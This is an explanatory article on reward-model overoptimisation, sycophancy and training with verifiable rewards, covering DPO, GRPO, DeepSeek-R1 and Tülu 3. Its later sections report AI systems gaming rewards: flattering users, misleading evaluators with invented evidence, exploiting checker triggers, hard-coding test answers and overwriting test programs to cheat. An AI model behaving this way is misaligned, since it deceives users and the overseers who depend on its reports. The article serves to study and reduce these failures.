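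Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling reduced two of the three kinds measured. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 began to give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

Newer evidence points to post-training as the source of at least one form of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 checkpoints from five model families. Dropping an answer after the user objected was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained one. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, though, so this alone doesn't show that human comparisons were responsible. When the objection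 named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update on 28 April (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

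OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may approve of a flattering reply but regret following its advice a month later. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, change its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and let more users test models before release. The first post included no experiment separating the effect of user feedback from that of the update's other changes.

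### Answers that persuade the evaluator

Gao and colleagues measured how far a proxy reward model departs from the evaluator it imitates. The evaluator can also be wrong, and their experiment could not detect a policy that exploited its errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for such exploitation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own tests. The researchers recruited 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience for the programming task, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

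For the reading task, the researchers used PPO to train policies against two reward models. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded each program for passing the problem's two simplest unit tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

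| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Rise in wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows evaluators accepting more errors on the same questions. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' verdicts became less accurate than random guessing.

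The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and with arguments that were consistent but false. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for. Nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception. The models had 7 billion parameters and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the size of the effect may differ for current models or more careful reviewers. But predicting these evaluators' approval more accurately would not remove the effect.

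### The same curve without a reward model

Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which train on the same kind of comparison but use different losses. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

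With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, which can also happen with rubric rewards. Runs with a loose constraint usually performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

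DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of responses that appear in the data. Suppose that, for one prompt, one labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. A policy that produces A half the time and B half the time minimises the loss, but so does one that makes both equally rare and almost always produces C, which no one has judged. Realistic datasets leave an enormous number of responses unjudged, and training can make bad ones more likely without increasing the loss.

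### What the remedies can fix

The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the version of the policy with the best gold score. This prevents the later decline in gold score but can't raise its peak. Accuracy on held-out comparisons may be a poor substitute for gold scores, because Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between how accurately a DPO or SLiC model ranked pairs and how good its summaries were.

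More comparisons can raise the achievable gain, though slowly. Aouad and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which response quality is normally distributed. The best of n responses is then about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, and choosing it gives a KL divergence close to ln n. The gain therefore grows with the square root of the KL divergence, as long as the evaluator can identify the best response. But M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, which also limits how good a response anyone can reliably pick out. If the developer allows a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of K and log M.

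The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size. On the paper's bounds, ten times as many comparisons justify another 1.2 to 2.3 nats, or about three to ten times as many samples in best-of-n. The researchers tested the dependence on M with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold scores with error-free labels, and about 95–96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M without the square root fit almost as well. The researchers used no human labels and selected among existing responses instead of training a policy, so their rule for the KL limit remains a hypothesis for RLHF.

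Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. If three models score a strange response 2.0, 0.4 and 0.5, the ensemble's score is 0.4, so one model's mistake does little harm. But if all three have learned to overrate length, they might score a padded response 1.5, 1.6 and 1.4, and the lowest score is still too high. Aouad and colleagues report that earlier studies found ensembles can reduce overoptimisation. In the title of one of those studies, Eisenstein and colleagues state that ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking.

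Fresh comparisons can keep the reward model up to date with the policy. The developer trains for a while, has people compare the policy's new responses, retrains the reward model and continues. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final gold score is

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 4, one round gives a gold score of 2.6 and four rounds give 4.0. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail once the rounds become very short. Retraining also does not change the loss from random noise, which lowers a.

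Fresh labels also have to be accurate. Wen and colleagues' evaluators made more mistakes after the policy had been trained, so a second round of comparisons from them could teach the reward model to score persuasive errors even higher. Ensembles and larger datasets have the same weakness, because they help the reward model predict evaluators' judgments without making those judgments more accurate. Giving evaluators more time or better tools might help, but it would make each label more expensive.

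When a problem has a known answer, a developer can replace both the learned reward model and the hurried evaluator with a program that compares the final number with the correct one. A wrong answer scores zero, however long, agreeable or convincing the explanation. The program isn't fitted to earlier responses, so it applies the same rule however much the policy changes. That made automatic checks attractive for mathematics and code. But the reward in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment also came from a program with no learned parameters. It ran only two simple tests per problem, and the policy learned to write incorrect code that passed them.

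## Replacing the reward model with an automatic check

The two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment formed a verifiable reward, although a weak one. Developers train reasoning models with the same kind of reward, but use fuller tests or answer keys. The procedure in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is:

1. Collect prompts that come with a known answer, a set of tests or a rule that a program can apply.
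2. Instruct the policy to mark its final answer, for example by putting it in a box or between two tags.
3. Sample a group of responses to each prompt and extract the marked part of each.
4. Compare that part with the known answer, or execute it.
5. Return 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't.

The check covers only the marked part, so the policy can write any amount of reasoning before it, up to the length limit. In the simplest set-up, responses that reach the limit before giving an answer score 0, but *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave unfinished responses −10 to encourage the policy to complete them.

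### Matching answers and running tests

The simplest check in mathematics is an exact match. It works well for GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers. Lambert and colleagues extracted the last number in each response and compared it with the answer key. Harder problems can have fractions, roots or formulas as answers, and the same answer can be written in several ways. A checker for these problems needs to test symbolic equivalence by parsing both expressions and checking whether their difference simplifies to zero.

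Suppose a prompt asks for the probability that two dice add up to nine. The key contains 1/9, and the policy writes eight responses.

| Marked answer | Reward, exact match | Advantage | Reward, symbolic equivalence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4/36 | 0 | −0.38 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 0.11 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1/12 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1/12 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.58 |
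| 5/36 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1/6 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.58 |
| None ("one in nine" in the text) | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.58 |

With symbolic equivalence, two of the eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. With exact match, the response that gave 4/36 becomes less likely even though it is right. The developer also has to decide whether to accept rounded decimals such as 0.11, and should tell the policy which form to use.

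In general, if a share p of the group is correct, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For code, the checker extracts the program from the response and runs it on a set of unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the expected output. It should do this in an isolated environment with a time limit, because some programs will crash or never stop. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the tests are:

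| Input | Expected output | Output of a program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1, −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 5, 5, 4 | 4 | 5 |

The program fails the third test, so its reward is 0. Without that test, its reward would have been 1, because any program that passes all the tests counts as correct during training.

A program can also check whether a response follows some instructions, such as a limit of 100 words or a required keyword. Lambert and colleagues added constraints from an existing list to ordinary requests and used a separate verification function for each type of constraint. Each function checks only whether the response meets the constraint. If the prompt asks for a summary of *Hamlet* in at most 100 words, both "A prince dies" and an accurate 99-word summary pass.

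### Prompts that are too easy or too hard

A group gives GRPO something to learn from only if it contains both right and wrong responses. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses is mixed is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Policy's success rate on the prompt | Mixed groups, 8 responses | Mixed groups, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% |
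| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% |
| 25% or 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Generating responses to a prompt that the policy always or never solves wastes computation. If GRPO includes a KL penalty, these responses still pull the policy back towards the reference model. Developers therefore sample several responses to each prompt from the starting policy and drop the prompts on which all the responses pass or all fail. Prompts that the policy never solves may have wrong answers in the key, so a few are worth inspecting.

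A small sample can be misleading because a prompt with a 5% success rate will produce no correct response in eight attempts about 66% of the time. The filter would therefore discard many prompts that could become useful later. Success rates also change as the policy improves. A developer can update the estimates for prompts in use with little extra computation, because training already produces new responses and scores for them, but has to retest the discarded prompts separately.

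Easy prompts are a problem for PPO too, because once the policy reliably solves a prompt, the actual reward is no higher than the second network's prediction. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 93.5% on GSM8K both before and after RLVR. Lambert and colleagues thought this was probably because the model was already close to the highest score it could reach.

### From checked answers to RLVR

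Developers used answer checks in training before RLVR had a name. In *DeepSeekMath*'s rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the correct final answer. For GRPO, they trained a reward model on labels from answer checks and used it to score the policy's responses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites *DeepSeekMath* as the source for RLVR, but in those GRPO runs the check influenced the policy only through the reward model.

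In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO with this learned reward outperformed an online version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which sampled solutions from the current policy. Rejection sampling uses only the correct solutions and treats them alike, while GRPO also makes the incorrect ones less likely, and would do so even with a reward of 0 or 1. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the learned reward was better than the check itself.

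In the RLVR stage of *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues used an automatic check as the reward. They described RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods that trained models on their own correct answers or on the results of running code. They used it for both mathematics and instruction constraints, and made it the last stage of a general training recipe, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

The training set had 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH and 14,973 with constraints. A correct response earned a reward of 10 instead of 1, a value that came from pilot experiments. *Tülu 3* used PPO and subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, so a reward of 10 let the policy move as far as a reward of 1 would with β a tenth as large. GRPO would have cancelled this factor of 10 when it divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

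| Model | GSM8K before and after | MATH before and after | IFEval (constraints) before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 84.3% → 87.6% | 42.0% → 43.7% | 81.1% → 82.4% |
| 70 billion | 93.5% → 93.5% | 62.3% → 63.0% | 82.6% → 83.2% |
| 405 billion | 94.2% → 95.5% | 59.9% → 67.3% | 85.0% → 86.0% |

Most of these gains are modest. They may also be slightly overstated, because the team chose, from many versions of the 8-billion-parameter model saved during training, the one that did best on MATH and IFEval. The average over all the benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points for that model and 0.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. Some runs of the smaller model reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. Weakening the KL penalty let the policy move further from its starting point and usually lowered the average.

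*Tülu 3* also tested adding a reward model's score to the check. The combined reward gave lower GSM8K scores than the check alone and noisier averages across benchmarks. *Tülu 3* still used a general reward model to set the initial parameters of PPO's second network, which predicts rewards, because that starting point worked best.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

RLVR became widely known in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *Nature* published a revised version that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The clearest test of the method was a preliminary model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The team skipped supervised fine-tuning because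 they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit the strategies the model tried.

For each question, the policy wrote 16 responses, each with its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the answer key, or compiled a program and ran it on predefined tests. The format part checked for the tags around the reasoning. Once every response in a group has the right format, the format part adds the same amount to each reward and no longer affects the advantages.

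*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using a neural reward model. The team had found that such a model may lead to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining it would take more computation and complicate the pipeline. The concern about reward hacking fits the results of Gao and colleagues.

The researchers tracked R1-Zero on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students. Average accuracy over 16 responses per question began at 15.6%. The January version of the paper reports a rise to 71.0%, and the version Guo and colleagues published in *Nature* reports 77.9%. Both report 86.7% when the most common answer among several responses is taken as the model's answer. The 2024 examination had only 30 problems, so these percentages are imprecise, but the increase is far too large to come from luck on a few questions.

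Responses also grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. They increasingly included checks of earlier steps and alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. None of these changes was rewarded directly. Guo and colleagues conclude that the pre-trained model already had substantial potential for complex reasoning, and researchers still dispute how much of the resulting ability is new. The starting model matters because the policy has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. For a smaller model of 32 billion parameters, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training on R1's responses worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly.

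R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was much weaker at general requests. For the final R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the pre-trained model on thousands of readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, including one for keeping to a single language. After another round of supervised fine-tuning, a second stage of reinforcement learning added reward models for general requests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, suggests that adding the reward models later protected the model's reasoning while it was still easily disrupted.

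| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| IFEval | 46.6% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferences on general requests) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (preferences on difficult requests) | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

DeepSeek-R1, the model that made verifiable rewards famous, also depended on learned reward models. The last stage of its training barely changed its mathematics scores but raised its AlpacaEval score by more than 25 points. That stage mixed reasoning and general data, so the reward models may not account for the whole gain. DeepSeek limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable reward, whereas it had trained R1-Zero for thousands.

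### What a check removes and what it keeps

A checker gives the same answer the same verdict every time, whereas human labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If the answer key is correct, a verdict on a prompt that the policy solves a quarter of the time carries about 0.81 bits of information, more than twice the earlier estimate of 0.36 bits for a human comparison. At a success rate of 5%, it carries only about 0.29 bits. Errors in the answer key or the tests are systematic rather than random.

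An answer check removes the direct reward for pleasing style. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists overfitting to such surface features among the weaknesses of preference-based reward models. R1-Zero's responses still got longer, but DeepSeek attributes this to the policy learning to solve problems with more reasoning. Because the check ignores style, a policy can also earn the full reward for reasoning that switches between languages, unless the developer adds a separate reward for readability.

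The third saving is in labelling, because people write an answer key once and a program can use it to check any number of responses. In some of their experiments, Lambert and colleagues went through the 7,473 GSM8K problems about 13 times, generating new responses on each pass without needing new labels. Most of the remaining cost is computation. The final run for the 405-billion-parameter model took 46 hours on 256 GPUs, or nearly 12,000 GPU-hours. Someone still has to find or write suitable problems, and this gets harder as the policy improves because the old problems become too easy.

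A single verdict still covers the whole response, as in a human comparison. Suppose one response in the group of eight correctly lists the ways to reach nine but then divides by 48 instead of 36. Its answer is 1/12, so every token gets an advantage of −0.58, including those in the correct steps. A response that guessed 1/12 would get the same advantage, while one that guessed the correct answer, 1/9, would get +1.73 for every token.

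One way to give credit for partial work is to score each reasoning step. *DeepSeekMath* tried this, setting each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards for the current step and all later ones. This worked better than giving the whole response one score. But the step scores came from another learned reward model, which brings back the problem that the automatic check was meant to avoid. Step labels are also hard to get right. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels in the PRM800K dataset were wrong, even though trained annotators had labelled it carefully.

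For code, the reward could instead be the share of tests passed. In the example above, the faulty program would earn two thirds rather than nothing. Partial credit gives the policy a signal on problems it can't yet solve completely, but it also rewards programs that handle only the easy cases.

### Tools, software and formal proofs

The same procedure can apply to responses that include actions, such as calling a calculator or search engine. The policy receives the tool's result and continues writing, and the checker still compares the final answer with the key. The trainer should leave the tool's output out of the update because the policy didn't write those tokens. R1 could not use search engines or calculators, but Guo and colleagues expected suitable training environments to be easy to build. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* later used this kind of training.

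Software tasks have a natural check, since a developer can ask the policy to fix a bug and then run the project's tests. But running tests can take much longer than comparing two numbers. If a project's tests take ten minutes, one group of 16 responses needs 160 minutes of machine time. *DeepSeek-R1* cites slow evaluation as the reason R1's training made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering, where R1 improved only modestly on its predecessor. The paper proposes running the tests in parallel with training, or using them to select good responses for supervised fine-tuning.

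Longer tasks also produce fewer successes. Suppose a policy must get all 20 steps of a task right, and it gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the task about 12% of the time, and 87% of groups of 16 attempts will contain both successes and failures. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, its success rate falls to about 1.2%, and only 17% of groups will be mixed. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the policy can't recover from mistakes, but it shows how quickly a single final check can become uninformative. Checking parts of the task separately would help, if a program can check their results.

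Formal proof allows a much stricter check. The policy writes a proof in the language of a proof assistant, a program that accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. A lucky final answer is no longer enough, but an almost complete proof still scores 0. *DeepSeekMath* used the proof assistant Isabelle to test its pre-trained models, though not as a reward for GRPO. To use a proof assistant for rewards, a developer has to translate each theorem into the formal language. If the translation is wrong, the policy can get the full reward for proving a different theorem.

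By September 2025, researchers were trying to extend R1's methods beyond mathematics and code (Gibney, 2025, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that reinforcement learning could work for any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however hard the task is for people. It gives writing as an example of a task where a reliable reward is difficult to build.

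## Tasks a check cannot score, and checks that score wrongly

Most requests for advice have no answer key. Suppose a parent writes, "My two-year-old has had a temperature of 39 °C since last night. Should I take her to hospital?" One good answer starts by asking whether the child is drinking and how alert she is. Another starts with the signs that she needs urgent help, such as difficulty breathing, a rash that doesn't fade under pressure or trouble waking her, and then explains how to keep her comfortable at home. A doctor might approve of both answers, even though they differ in wording, content and emphasis.

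A program could check surface features of these answers, but each check would pass some bad answers and fail some good ones.

| Check | Bad answer that passes | Good answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with "No" | "No, fevers are always harmless." | "Usually not, but go now if she is hard to wake." |
| Contains "breathing" and "rash" | "A rash or trouble breathing can wait until Monday." | One that describes "struggling for air" and "spots that stay when you press a glass on them" |
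| Has at most 100 words | "Give her aspirin and let her sleep." | A clear 140-word answer with warning signs and advice on fluids |

Aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in children, so the last bad answer is dangerous as well as thin. An answer can also be good in some respects and poor in others. It may be accurate but leave the most urgent sign until the last line, or be clear and kind but never mention when to call a doctor. Gunjal and colleagues say RLVR does not extend easily to medicine because judging a response involves several criteria and there is often no single correct answer. Chen and colleagues describe a "verification gap" in open-ended tasks, which became more visible after verifiable rewards succeeded in mathematics and code.

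In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, which introduces the Rubicon model, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue that the supply of objectively checkable questions is "ultimately finite", even in mathematics and programming, and that this limits how far RLVR can scale. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because a program can generate arithmetic problems and their answers without end. It is more convincing for problems that are varied, realistic and hard enough to teach a capable policy something.

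### Stretching the check

One way to cover more subjects is to find questions with short answers, or rewrite questions to have them. The parent's question could become "At what temperature does a baby under three months need urgent medical attention?", with 38 °C in the answer key. The policy can learn the threshold this way, but the reward no longer measures how well it advises a worried parent.

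To collect short-answer questions for *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about 5 million instructions from the web. They returned to the original pages for human-written answers and used a language model to select questions with short, checkable answers, which left about 1 million. They then removed the easier mathematics questions and every question that a second model got right in all eight attempts or wrong in all eight. The remaining 230,000 questions covered physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects, but made up less than 5% of the original collection. Many questions were dropped because their pages had no accessible answer, so this percentage doesn't show what share of all questions a program could check.

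Answers in these subjects vary more in form than answers in mathematics. A rule-based checker rejected "4.9 N·m" when the reference answer was "4.9 J", although a newton-metre of work is a joule. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to read the question and reason about whether the policy's short answer was equivalent to the reference answer. Of about 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct, the rules accepted 22.2% and the trained verifier 78.7%. The comparison favours the verifier, because Gemini also supplied the verifier's training labels, and it doesn't measure how many wrong answers either method accepts.

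The trained policies differed much less. After 120 steps, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the verifier scored 2.0 points higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, than one trained with the rules, and 0.4 points higher on mathematics. The range of questions seems to have mattered more. When Ma and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on all subjects, it reached 43.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 38.9% when they used only the mathematics questions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong verifier model matters much more when answers are harder to check.

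The reward in *General-Reasoner* also includes a penalty of 0.05 for each unit of difference in length between the answer and the reference, up to 0.5. GRPO can magnify even a small penalty. If every response in a group is correct, but half earn 1.0 and half earn 0.9, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the whole update depends on length.

This kind of verifier works only if all correct answers mean the same thing. If the reference were one doctor's reply to the parent, the verifier would have to either reject good replies that gave different advice or accept replies that were merely similar to it.

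Other methods replace the verifier with the policy's own predictions. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced VeriFree, in which the policy writes its reasoning and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. If the policy would go on to write the reference 30% of the time, an exact-match check would return an average of 0.3 over many samples, and VeriFree uses that 0.3 directly. *RLPR* (2025) instead uses the average probability of the reference's tokens. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, VeriFree's reward is their product, 0.072, while *RLPR* gives 0.6, so a single unexpected token lowers the reward less.

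These methods don't use a verifier, so they save the memory and computation it would need, and the policy has no verifier errors to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that *RLPR*'s reward ranked correct responses above incorrect ones about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 69% for a model verifier and 61% for rules. But likelihood rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. For the parent's question, the reference might be a 150-word paragraph, and reasoning would get a higher reward for predicting that paragraph's wording than for leading to an equally good reply with different wording.

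A trainer can score answers without a reference by treating the most common answer in each group as correct. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of these majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers varied, so even when the majority answer was wrong, most other wrong answers didn't match it and were correctly marked wrong. In another run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. The method also needs answers short enough to count as identical, so it can't score medical advice.

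A judge can score any response, for example from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues rescaled such scores to between 0 and 1 and used them as the reward. They also tried showing the judge a reference answer, and both versions did worse than their best rubric reward. A bare score requires no answer key or criteria, but it leaves the judge to decide what matters for each prompt. If the judge gives one of 16 equally good replies to the parent a 7 and the rest an 8, GRPO pushes strongly against that reply, and the developer can't tell whether the lower score was due to a missing warning sign, the tone or nothing in particular.

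### How often checkers are wrong

Checkers also make mistakes in mathematics and code, where RLVR is supposed to be most reliable. A false positive is a wrong response that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. If a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong responses and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, wrong responses earn ρ⁺ on average and correct ones earn 1 − ρ⁻. The gap between them is

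$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect checker has J = 1. At J = 0, right and wrong responses earn the same average reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from. When J is below zero, training favours wrong responses. The formula assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether a response is correct.

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from several studies:

| Checker | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted |
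|---|---|---|
| Rules, mathematics | 7–14% on average | Very few (at least 99% of accepted answers were correct) |
| Rules, general science | 42–65% | Not given |
| Rules, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct responses. Language models usually err by accepting wrong ones, but the last row shows that learned models can also reject correct ones. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The checker's false-negative rate is a different figure, because it also depends on how many correct responses the checker accepted.

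False positives do the most damage on hard prompts. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time and the checker accepts 5% of wrong responses, about 49% of the rewarded responses are wrong, even if the checker accepts every correct one. If the policy solves the prompt half the time, the share is under 5%.

A checker's scores depend heavily on its configuration. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically identical answers. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes how its developers compared several checkers by hand before training, and warns that Math-Verify, which they used extensively, can still fail on unusual formats and on problems with several answers.

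*TinyV* and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reduce false negatives by having a model recheck answers that the rules reject. With *TinyV*'s small model, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. The checking model also accepts some wrong answers, but *TinyV* did not report how often.

Tests for code more often accept wrong programs. When researchers gave the HumanEval benchmark 80 times as many tests, models' scores fell by as much as 28.9%. For MBPP, another set of programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that a fuller set rejected. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong, and the fuller set had rejected the rest incorrectly.

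The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes from real software projects, accept some incorrect fixes and reject some correct ones. An automated attacker found known-incorrect fixes that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Such tests distort the scores that developers report, and in a training set they would make a model less likely to produce correct fixes.

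### Errors that a policy can exploit

An error harms training more when the policy can learn to cause it. Random errors can cause surprisingly little damage. In one experiment in the *Checking the Checkers* survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

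The outcome is different when a particular feature of a response triggers the checker's error. In another experiment, researchers made an arithmetic checker accept any response that contained the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it offered too little advantage over answering correctly.

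Policies also find triggers that nobody planted. One language-model judge tended to approve responses with generic openings, and after a policy was trained against it, 94% of that policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". False negatives can also shape behaviour, as when a policy whose checker rejected English answers learned to answer in Chinese.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes correcting the update for the verifier's known error rates. The simpler of its corrections needs only the false-negative rate, which the trainer can estimate by having a small model recheck some rejected answers. The trainer must apply this correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. With real checkers, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Gupta and Joshi report that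 no one has tested them against errors that the policy can exploit.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A policy can also exploit a test that works as written. In the previous section, the tests for the second-largest number had three inputs, with expected outputs of 2, −2 and 4. A program that recognises those inputs and returns the expected outputs passes all three tests without comparing any numbers. If the policy can access the files that run the tests, it may also be able to change the result. Hiding the test inputs makes it harder to hard-code the answers, and blocking access to the test files prevents the policy from tampering with them.

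In one experiment, a small model called Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that tested its work. It learned to cheat in 99.9% of its responses, and its true success rate was 1.2%. Models can also exploit the scripts that grade tasks involving tools. Across 13 leading models, the rate of exploitation ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Strengthening the graders reduced exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the real tasks.

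Models don't always learn to exploit weak tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which faulty MBPP tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But accuracy on new problems barely changed, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. In another study, only two of eight models learned to cheat without first seeing examples of it.

Cheating also makes a capable model's abilities hard to measure. METR, a research organisation, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that this length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated.

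### What RLVR adds to the base model

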